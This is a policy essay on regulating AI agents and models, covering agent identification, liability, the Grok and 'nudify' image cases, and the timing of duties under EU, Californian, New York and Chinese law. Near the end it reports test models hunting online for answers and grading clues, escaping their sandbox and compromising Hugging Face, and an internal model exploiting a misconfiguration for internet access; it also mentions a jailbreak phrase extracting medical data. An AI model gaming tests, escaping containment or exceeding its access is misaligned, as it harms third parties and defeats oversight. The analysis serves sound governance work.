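Deployers' powers also depend on what the product allows. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that could act on their own had none. On some business platforms, customers could stop all of their agents at once but not individual ones. Twelve of the 30 agents offered either no usage monitoring or only a notice when the customer reached a limit. Staufer and colleagues read documents and did not test the products, so some products may have controls that are not publicly described.

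Good records must cover more than the model. *Auditable Agents* (2026) criticises an earlier logging scheme that recorded events such as fine-tuning but left out tool calls, approvals and work passed to other agents. In the wholesaler's case, an investigator would need the fraudster's email, Alder's payment command, the permission that allowed it and the bank's response. A record showing only that the company was using Alder that day would be of little help.

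### Identifying agents

Even detailed logs may show the wrong actor. People often give an agent their own password, so the bank's records show the wholesaler's owner as having made a payment that the agent made. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes credentials that name both the person who delegated the task and the agent that carried it out. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that every running copy needs its own identifier, because otherwise nobody can tell which of ten identical agents made a mistake.

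Websites need a different kind of proof because they deal with agents that strangers operate. In one method, Web Bot Auth, the agent's operator digitally signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a public key that the operator has published. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, uses this method to recognise agents. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains how operators can apply to join the company's directory.

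Adoption is at an early stage. Of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven published stable names and network addresses that a website could check, and six made their traffic look like it came from an ordinary Chrome browser. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) reports that by August 2026 some cloud agents signed their traffic, but others worked inside the customer's own browser and might be impossible to tell from the customer. Meunier and Major's version of the signing protocol is still a draft, which expires on 28 December 2026.

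Government work is also slow. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible NIST project on identifying agents, limiting their access and logging what they do. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments to help shape a draft project description. The first phase would cover agents inside businesses and leave out unknown agents from elsewhere, the ones a shop or a bank most needs to recognise.

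A valid signature confirms who holds the key, but an ordinary script could be using an agent's identity, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out. The signature also doesn't show that anyone authorised the action. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, stresses that knowing which software made a request reveals very little about whether to allow it. A supplier might know that an order came from the wholesaler's agent without knowing whether the owner had agreed to spend $5,000. *AI Identity* (2026) found in April that no technical standard covered the whole chain of delegation, from the person through the agent to any helpers it creates.

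Operators have a reason not to identify their agents, because a website that recognises an agent can block it. Steele reports that some retailers already ban agents, and Flanagan notes that an agent which buys exactly what its user wants never sees an advertisement. Amazon threatened legal action over Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent that did not identify itself. Perplexity maintains that its assistants work like human ones and so may ignore rules that websites set for automated crawlers. That argument may be fair when an agent reads one page for one person, but it is a poor reason not to identify the agent to a shop that is about to take a payment.

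When websites recognise agents by their network addresses, large companies with their own address ranges also have an advantage over small operators such as researchers and open-source projects. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) therefore favours signed requests, which any operator can use.

Identifying an agent can also expose its user's private information. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If every service sees the same identifier, someone could combine the records and learn about both the condition and the interview. The airline needs to know that the agent is allowed to buy the ticket, but not why the user is travelling. Using a different identifier for each service would reduce the risk. The user or deployer would keep the full record,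 which an investigator could see only with good grounds.

Because some agents will never identify themselves, Loosemore also recommends limiting the action itself. A bank can cap payments, ask the customer to confirm unusual ones, send receipts and offer a way to undo a payment. These measures would have given the wholesaler a chance to stop the $18,000 payment even if the bank didn't know that software was making it.

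## Rules on use and liability for harm

Lawmakers can regulate what people do with AI and leave the models alone. A bank works in a similar way when it delays a suspicious payment to protect a customer, without knowing whether a person or a program requested it. Lawmakers can prohibit an act, such as fraud. They can require a licence for a profession or a product, so that a system for diagnosing illness needs approval as other medical devices do. Or they can permit an activity and hold somebody liable if it causes harm.

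None of this requires access to a model. Posing as a supplier to steal $18,000 is fraud whether the thief writes the email by hand or with Alder, and a court can convict the thief without ever seeing Alder's weights. It does need other things:

- Detection. The wholesaler will notice the missing money, but a woman may never learn that a stranger has made a fake nude picture of her.
- Attribution. Investigators have to connect the harm to a person or a company.
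- A defendant within reach. A judgment is worth little against someone who is penniless or in a country that won't enforce it.
- A harm that somebody can repair. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) cites a journalist whose ChatGPT agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs. A refund puts that right, but no payment can make people forget a humiliating picture.

Sexualised images of real people are a good test of such rules. Hardly anyone defends making them without consent, and regulators have acted against both a large company and small, obscure websites.

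### Grok's image tool

Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok, a chatbot available in his social network, X. According to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026), xAI launched an image-editing feature on 29 December 2025. Users soon gave Grok photographs of real women and children and told it to undress them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

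| Date | Event | Days after launch |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opens an investigation | 14 |
| 15 January | Ofcom notes that X says it has introduced safeguards | 17 |
| 16 January | California's attorney general demands that xAI stop | 18 |
| 26 March | An Amsterdam court bans the practice | 87 |
| 14 October | Ofcom's case enters its decision phase | 289 |

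X changed the tool before any of these authorities had reached a decision. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the change but kept its investigation open. By then, a nationwide restriction on Grok had taken effect in Malaysia (Daily Sabah, *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images*, 2026). Bad publicity and the threat of being blocked probably influenced X more in those two weeks than any legal ruling. X could also respond quickly because Grok ran as a hosted service.

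The changes were modest. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* describes a block on generating such images in places where they are illegal, and a rule that only paying subscribers could create or edit images through the Grok account on X. Requiring payment makes users easier to identify. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) recounts Reuters' finding that Grok would still sexualise people even when the user said those people had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that had found explicit material still on Grok's platform.

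Authorities relied on different laws. Ofcom was investigating whether X, as a platform, had protected people in the UK from illegal content. In California, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) treated the company as taking part in making and distributing the images. One of the laws Bonta cited, on deepfake pornography, had been in force for only two weeks, according to CalMatters (2026).

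The Dutch case began because Offlimits, an organisation that fights online sexual abuse, thought regulators were moving too slowly (Jahangir, 2026, *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*). The judge prohibited xAI and Grok from producing or distributing images that undress people without their explicit permission, and barred the company from offering Grok on X while in breach (Cyprus Mail, 2026, *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images*). The ban protects people who live in the Netherlands, so blocking users there isn't enough, because someone in another country can upload a Dutch resident's photograph. Offlimits (2026), which won the case, therefore argues that Grok may not offer the function anywhere, since it doesn't check where the person in the picture lives. xAI seems to have no other way to be sure of complying.

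The penalty was €100,000 a day, capped at €10 million. A company that ignored the order would reach the cap after 100 days and owe nothing more under the order, so the penalty was a weak threat to a large firm. PPC Land reports that the cap applied separately to each of three companies, so together they could owe at most €30 million.

Vergnolle objects that the EU already had a law for this. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess and reduce the risks of their services. X had filed three annual reports without assessing Grok, and in one of them it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The European Commission's investigation was still unresolved in early December 2026.

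### "Nudify" services and the EU's ban

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a prohibition to the EU's AI Act, and the prohibition took effect on 2 December 2026. It leaves developers free to build the underlying technical ability but bars providers from marketing a system meant for making non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. It also covers a general-purpose system if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no reasonable safeguards against them. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for that purpose, so a company doesn't become liable for using a poorly protected image generator to draw shoes.

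Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Systems already on the market are not exempt, according to the guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices*.

The rule's most obvious targets are "nudify" websites, which exist to undress people in photographs. On the morning the ban began, nine of the ten most visited were still accessible in Germany and Italy. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) describes a test in which reporters gave ten such sites a realistic picture of an invented woman or man. No site rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The ban doesn't cover pictures of invented people, so the test didn't prove a violation, but it suggests that the sites checked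 for consent only by asking users to tick a box. Mantzarlis proposes letting testers use real photographs donated by volunteers.

One day is too little time to call the ban a failure, though the sites could read the final text from July. The one site that seemed to have closed was, according to NewsIreland.EU, subject to Estonian law. This fits the idea that a regulator succeeds where it can find a defendant.

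At least two sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, the name of a family of downloadable models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The label doesn't show whether the sites ran their own copies or rented access from a hosting company, which could cut them off.

| | Grok on X | "Nudify" site with its own copy of a model | Person with a copy at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse a request | xAI | The site's operator | Only the user |
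| Whom a regulator can pursue | A large, known company | A small operator, often offshore | The user, if police can identify them |
| Who else can help | App stores, advertisers | Web hosts, domain registrars, payment firms, search engines | Platforms where the pictures appear |
| What happens after enforcement | The change applies to every user | The operator may reopen under a new name | Other copies keep working |

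The new prohibition mostly does not cover the people in the last column. In the text published by Osborne Clarke (2026), the AI Act's duties on deployers do not apply to individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph may be committing a crime under national law, but the AI Act gives regulators little power to act against them.

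It makes sense to regulate the websites through the businesses they depend on. Mantzarlis found that they relied on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google, and that Meta had carried advertisements for the platform behind one of them. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of these tools. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) go further and recommend legal duties for app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars. They searched for all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 sites and found that about one in six of the women appeared in, or in connection with, deepfake pornography. Eight women appeared in manipulated sexual images, but the connection was often indirect. For example, pages about 22 members placed a link to a nudify app next to their biography or portrait.

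Closing a site this way doesn't require finding its owner. A payment company can stop serving the site, just as a registrar can withdraw its address. But private companies may drop lawful customers to avoid trouble, so a duty of this kind should come with a way to appeal.

### Who pays when a system causes harm?

Suppose someone types the phrase that overrides Alder's training into the insurer's system and obtains a customer's medical history. The customer could sue for negligence, which means proving that the defendant owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused the damage. American judges sometimes test what is reasonable with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

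B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss. If a filter costs $20,000 a year and removes a 5 percent yearly chance of a $1 million leak, it prevents an expected loss of $50,000, so the insurer should have installed it.

The insurer could have made that calculation only if it knew, or should have known, about the phrase. Before the researcher's discovery, it probably had no reason to know. Once Alder's developer has warned its customers, an insurer that does nothing will struggle to defend its position. If the developer knew about the phrase and kept quiet, the customer has a better case against the developer.

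Deployers are often the easiest to sue because the victim has dealt with them directly. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. The passenger never had to find out who had built the model.

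Product liability is a better route to the developer. The claimant must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but in many cases needn't show that the maker was careless. Courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the companion app Character.AI, and also Google, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, rather than about the ideas its characters expressed, and let the mother pursue Google as an alleged component supplier. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or who had caused the death.

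A bill in Congress would remove some of the doubt by defining AI systems as products, and it could make both developers and deployers liable (Mondaq's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*). It would still be difficult to tell a fault in a model from a mistake by the company that deployed it, a problem raised in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026).

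One way around this is joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any responsible party and leaves the parties to divide the cost among themselves. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, would apply it to developers, distributors and deployers. If a court found Alder's developer 60 percent responsible for a $1 million loss and the insurer 40 percent, the customer could collect the full $1 million from the insurer, which could then claim $600,000 from the developer. If the developer were bankrupt or out of reach abroad, the insurer would bear that loss instead of the customer. An insurer would therefore have good reason to examine a model closely before buying it.

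### When somebody has changed the model

Liability is harder to assign if the insurer has retrained Alder, or if a stranger has downloaded it and removed its refusals. A manufacturer is usually responsible for the product as it left the factory. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. It treats a person who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control as the manufacturer of the modified product.

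The Future of Life Institute's summary of its proposed bill would keep the developer liable unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably alters" the model. The bill's statement of purpose mentions only substantial alteration. Developers know that people remove refusals from published models, so that change is substantial but foreseeable. The developer would remain liable for it under the summary's wording, but might not under the statement of purpose.

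European lawmakers chose a more lenient approach for sexual images. Providers have to anticipate attempts to get past their safeguards "without significant technical modification", and what they must do after a reported bypass depends partly on how they released the system. A company that hosts its system might have to track misuse and fix the weakness, while a developer that has published its weights would probably have to do less. AlgorithmWatch (2026) had argued similarly that open-source providers who take proper precautions should not be liable when others misuse or jailbreak their systems.

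This is fair to a small research group, but it could reward a large developer for giving up control. If a developer published a model without first testing a retrained version, a sensible compromise would be to hold it liable for any harm the test would have revealed.

Some proposals would make developers liable regardless of fault. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a second bill that would make developers pay for catastrophic harm without proof of negligence or a defect. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as the publication Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The Act would clearly cover an agent that broke into a stranger's network while doing an ordinary task, but much less clearly one that broke in on a thief's instructions, because the user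 intended the break-in. It therefore deals mainly with unreliable models and leaves most deliberate misuse to other laws.

### The case for regulating use

Laws about use are familiar to judges, who know what fraud and negligence are and don't need a new definition each time developers change how they build models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) observe in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that many foreseeable misuses of AI are already illegal. Lorica would start from existing law within each industry for much the same reason.

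Rules on use can also be proportionate. The ability to edit a photograph of a human body is useful to a clothes shop and a surgeon, and a law about consent doesn't restrict either of them. Similarly, the AI Act generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a system goes on the market. In the United States, a draft federal statute by Ball would let the states regulate uses and deployments while setting uniform national rules for developers.

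Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that use rules are a light burden. A rule on deployers can require thousands of businesses to document and assess the same tool, and some will decide not to use AI at all. That criticism is fair for rules that require paperwork, but it has less force against a plain prohibition, which places almost no burden on a law-abiding company.

### Harms too large to pay for

The more serious problem is that liability comes after the harm. For a wrong airfare this hardly matters, but nobody can compensate the victims of an epidemic in full, and a developer can't pay more than it owns. If a disaster with probability p would cause harm H, and the developer has assets A, its expected payment is at most

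p × min(H, A)

Suppose a developer has $20 billion and its AI system has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm to society is $1 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only $20 million because it cannot pay more than it has. A company that thought only about lawsuits would therefore have no reason to spend $100 million on a precaution that removed the risk, even though society would avoid ten times that much expected harm.

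Compulsory insurance would make more money available to pay claims and give insurers a reason to inspect developers. Lorica doubts that insurers could set a price with so little history. A writer for LawAI suggests holding developers liable for more than the actual damage when a smaller harm suggests that a catastrophe was reasonably likely. If an agent disabled one hospital's computers and could as easily have disabled a thousand, the developer would owe more than that hospital's losses. This is a good idea because it lets the law respond to a warning, but it works only if there is a warning before the catastrophe, and courts would have to estimate damages for harm that didn't happen.

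Supporters of strict liability say it would encourage developers to make models safe before release. It probably would, for harms that developers can foresee and afford to pay for. It does much less to deter users who expect never to be caught. Köver (2026) notes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that an email address is enough to sign up for a nudify service, and someone who runs a downloaded model at home doesn't need even that.

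### Protection that doesn't depend on the model

Society can also make attacks less likely to succeed, no matter who has the model, most simply by repairing software. Once a company fixes a flaw in its login page, attackers can't use that flaw, whether they found it with Fable 5, a downloaded model or their own skill.

The speed of repairs is what matters. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in a program that 10,000 organisations use, and a downloadable model will be able to find it six months later. If half of the organisations still exposed install the repair each month, the number left after six months is

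10,000 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 156

If only a quarter of them do so each month, about 1,780 are left. Publishing a repair can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions to see what changed, so organisations that are slow to install it may be in more danger after the announcement than before. Governments could reduce the delay by paying to maintain widely used free software and by requiring makers of connected devices to supply repairs for a fixed number of years.

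Biology has a similar checkpoint. A model can describe a dangerous virus, but most people who wanted to build one would have to order DNA from a manufacturer, which can check the sequence and the customer before shipping. The check fails if even one manufacturer skips it, so it works best as a legal duty on all of them.

For sexual images, the equivalent is to stop them from spreading. In September 2026, Ofcom warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. This requirement applies regardless of which model made an image. Platforms can compute a digital fingerprint of a known image and block later uploads that match it, including slightly altered ones. They have no fingerprint of a new image until someone reports it, so the victim's friends or colleagues may be the first to see it. Shultz and colleagues point out that British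 and American rules now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, while the EU has set no fixed deadline.

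## When legal duties begin: training, internal use, release or use

A platform that removes a faked picture within 48 hours still acts after the harm has begun. Lawmakers who want to act sooner have to choose an earlier event that starts a legal duty. It could be the start of training, the developer's first internal use of the model, the model's release, or its use by a business for a particular purpose. The choice also affects who has to comply. Before release, only the developer has the model, but once an employer or a bank is using it, the duty can fall on them as well.

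| Law | Whom it mainly binds | What starts the main duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers | Placing the model on the EU market | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of systems | Sale or first use for a listed purpose | Starts in December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Training, internal use and release | In force |
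| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Much the same as in California | Starts in January 2027 |
| China's generative AI measures | Companies that serve the public | Launch of a public service | In force |

### The EU's rules for models

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Anyone who places one on the EU market must write technical documentation, provide the information that companies building on the model need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

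Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce "systemic" risks such as help with weapons, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate is:

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If Alder's developer trained its 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the total was about 6.3 × 10²⁴.

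| Calculations used in training | Legal effect | Does Alder exceed it? |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a text-generating model as general-purpose | Yes |
| 10²⁵ | The EU presumes systemic risk | No |
| 10²⁶ | California and New York treat the model as a frontier model | No |

A developer that learns its model will pass 10²⁵ has two weeks to notify the Commission, so this duty can begin before training ends.

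The model rules have applied since 2 August 2025, although models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules only on 2 August 2026, a date the EU kept when it postponed other parts of the Act, as the law firm Cooley explains.

The Commission can now demand documents and test a model itself. It can then require the developer to fix a breach, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls this a "request", but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawal stops further supply. Recall, as the Act defines it for systems, means getting the product back, taking it out of service or disabling it. A developer can quickly recall a hosted model, but not weights it has already published.

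A developer need not write documentation for regulators or for companies that build on its model if the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and the weights and architecture are public. It still needs a copyright policy and a training summary. Models with systemic risk don't get this exemption. The Commission's guidelines also exclude licences that demand a separate commercial agreement from some users. Moonshot requires one from large hosting businesses, so Kimi K3 might not qualify even if it poses no systemic risk.

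The exemption is reasonable for small research projects, whose models anyone can download and test. But a company that builds on such a model may want to know which tests the developer ran and what the results were, and it can't learn that from the weights.

### A small firm that ranks job applicants

Suppose Alder's developer has published the weights under a qualifying licence. An eight-person firm in Dublin downloads them, trains Alder further on 20,000 old job applications and sells employers a tool that ranks candidates.

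Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third as much computation as the original training. If each application has 2,500 tokens, the firm trains on 50 million tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 50 million = 2.1 × 10¹⁹

A third of Alder's original training is 2.1 × 10²⁴, which is 100,000 times what the firm used, so the firm hasn't become the provider of a model. The threshold protects small firms from rules meant for large developers. But because it measures the amount of training rather than the danger of the result, someone who spends a few hundred dollars training away a model's refusals also stays far below it.

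The firm is still the provider of a system, because it sells a product with its own purpose. Euronews (2025) listed CV analysis among its examples of high-risk use. The Act makes exceptions for minor tasks, such as converting CVs to a common format, but never for a system that profiles people. A tool that ranks candidates by how well they are likely to perform is profiling them.

| Actor | Role under the Act | Main duties | Start |
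|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's developer | Provider of the model | Copyright policy, training summary | August 2025 |
| The Dublin firm | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, check the training data for bias, document and register the system, make human oversight possible | December 2027 |
| An employer that buys the tool | Deployer | Follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge, keep logs for at least six months, inform candidates | December 2027 |

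The firm and its customers originally had until August 2026 to comply. The EU moved the deadline to 2 December 2027 in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Cooley attributes the delay mainly to technical standards that were not ready. The deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities is August 2030.

Even before then, data protection and discrimination law protect a rejected candidate. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned systems that infer people's emotions at work. The Commission reads this ban as covering recruitment, so the firm could not offer to score how confident a candidate looks on video. If the firm added a chatbot to interview candidates, it would have to make sure they knew they were talking to a machine.

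Under the transition rules, a system on sale before December 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules unless its design later changes significantly. If the firm launches before that date, it has a reason to keep the old version, even if a newer one would treat candidates more fairly.

An employer can also become a provider, for instance by selling the tool under its own name, changing it substantially, or giving a general-purpose chatbot a high-risk purpose. A manager who pastes 50 CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best five may therefore give the employer duties designed for software companies. Few managers will know this, so a warning from the chatbot's provider would help.

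The EU's AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. The Dublin firm built its tool on another company's model, so it answers to an Irish authority. If the tool ranks women lower, that authority has to find out whether the bias came from Alder or from the 20,000 applications, and it may need the AI Office's help to question Alder's developer.

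### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue:

- They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it.
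- The framework must cover risks from internal use, including a model that evades the company's oversight.
- They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months.
- When they release a new model, they must publish a report on it, including the results of those risk assessments.

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold.

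*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving the state ways to check their claims. The report defends this approach on the grounds that lawmakers lack evidence, and that requiring companies to disclose more will produce it. That is a sensible way to start, but SB 53 doesn't set a standard that a model must meet, so a company with a weak framework can comply simply by following it. The report recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

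New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that ban and copied much of California's approach, including the two thresholds. It sets a shorter deadline than California's for reporting an incident, 72 hours, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has also adopted a framework inspired by SB 53.

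Neither state's frontier law would affect a job-screening firm that used Alder, because Alder's training took about a sixteenth of the computation needed for a model to fall under those laws. Americans who want protection from a biased hiring tool have to rely on employment law and other state rules.

### Washington in 2026

Congress has not passed a comparable law, so the federal government has relied on the president's powers and on pressure. President Trump issued an executive order on AI on 2 June 2026, but executive orders instruct federal agencies and can bind private companies only where Congress or the Constitution has given the president that power. When the government wanted to restrict Fable 5 ten days later, it turned to export-control law.

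In late September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House's "SI Force" has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Breaking a voluntary promise is not in itself illegal, but after the June letter to Anthropic, few companies will assume they can safely ignore the White House.

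Three proposals from members of Congress would replace these arrangements with legal duties. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
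| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards and tests before internal or external deployment |
| Limits on the pace of development | None reported | None reported | The government may require them |

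The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest in regulating what companies do internally. It would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require a minimum of human oversight, which would in effect ban fully automated AI research. Commerce could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 in less than three months, so the models Congress has in mind when it votes could be several generations old by the time most of the rules apply.

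Opinion in Congress about state laws has shifted quickly. In June, a draft by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The first FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, also sought uniform national standards, with duties that varied by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). None of the three current proposals would override a stronger state law. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer.

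### China's rules for public services

China regulates generative AI mainly when a company offers it to the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services that produce text, images, audio or video for people in mainland China. They expressly exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A Chinese bank can therefore use a model for its own analysts without following the Measures, but may have to follow them once it puts the same model in its customer app.

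A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. A 2024 technical document describes the tests, for which the provider prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. Limiting both kinds of error is good design, but many of the forbidden answers are political, and a government that values free speech would not want to copy that list.

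China's 2023 ethics rules require an additional expert review for some research projects, including work on highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger people's safety or health. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content. The main change in 2026 was an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January and added the law's first article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it doesn't set out detailed duties for developers. China still has no general AI law, and its specific rules on generative AI largely don't cover a powerful model that a company keeps for its own engineers.

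### A model at work before its release

Suppose Alder's developer begins training a much larger successor in January, with 2 × 10²⁶ calculations planned. In April it gives the model to its own engineers, who let it write code and run experiments. It releases the model to customers in October. If the developer is a large company that sells in all three places, its duties would begin roughly like this:

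| Month | Event | EU AI Act | SB 53 | China's generative AI measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Training starts | Notify the Commission | Framework covers the model | No duty |
| April | Engineers start using it | Unclear | Regular summaries of internal-use risks | No duty |
| October | Public release | All model duties | Public report | Assessment and filing before launch |

A law that starts only at release does not cover the six months from April to October. During that time, the model may have access to the developer's source code and computing power, and perhaps to the internet. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that internal versions may also lack the refusals and filters in the version customers use.

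An accident in July 2026 showed that a model can harm people who have no access to it. OpenAI was testing unreleased models on a set of cybersecurity problems, and the models looked online for the answers and for clues to how the company was grading them. The test environment should have kept them off the open internet, but they broke out and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts many published models. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, blame weak controls and a lack of monitoring, which let the models keep trying with as much time and computing power as they needed. They also mention attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States, and a report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Many of those incidents were presumably trivial.

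OpenAI had another problem in September, when an internal model used a network misconfiguration to get limited internet access. Lorica recounts that the company paused some training while it improved its defences.

It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers models like these. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. According to its preamble, the model duties should also not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that these processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. An unreleased model that writes most of the code for a company's public chatbot might count as essential to that product, or it might count as an ordinary office tool.

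OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* contrasts this with assessments that US state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, probably helped, because it calls for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. A single report from a company that had also told the public doesn't show that the Act would have forced a more secretive developer to report.

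SB 53 explicitly mentions internal use, so it is clearer than the EU Act on this point. But its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from stolen weights or a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that substantially raises such a risk. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it to California. Legislators could fix this fairly easily by extending the definition to any unauthorised access by a model to someone else's computers.

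In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, an October analysis for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Amos Toh (2026) argued that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. MacCarthy and Beier take up this argument. They think better test environments would help but can't guarantee that a capable model stays inside them, and that competition stops any one company from slowing down alone. They therefore want policymakers to oversee the creation of scientific protocols for AI research. In September, a coalition of campaign groups had asked Senate leaders, in a letter published by ARI (2026), for more examination of models before internal as well as external deployment.

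The case for applying legal duties to research is convincing for the largest developers. In the summer's incidents, experiments did not stay in the laboratory, and the expectation that they will is the usual reason for exempting research. A threshold such as California's 10²⁶ calculations would exempt nearly all university researchers.

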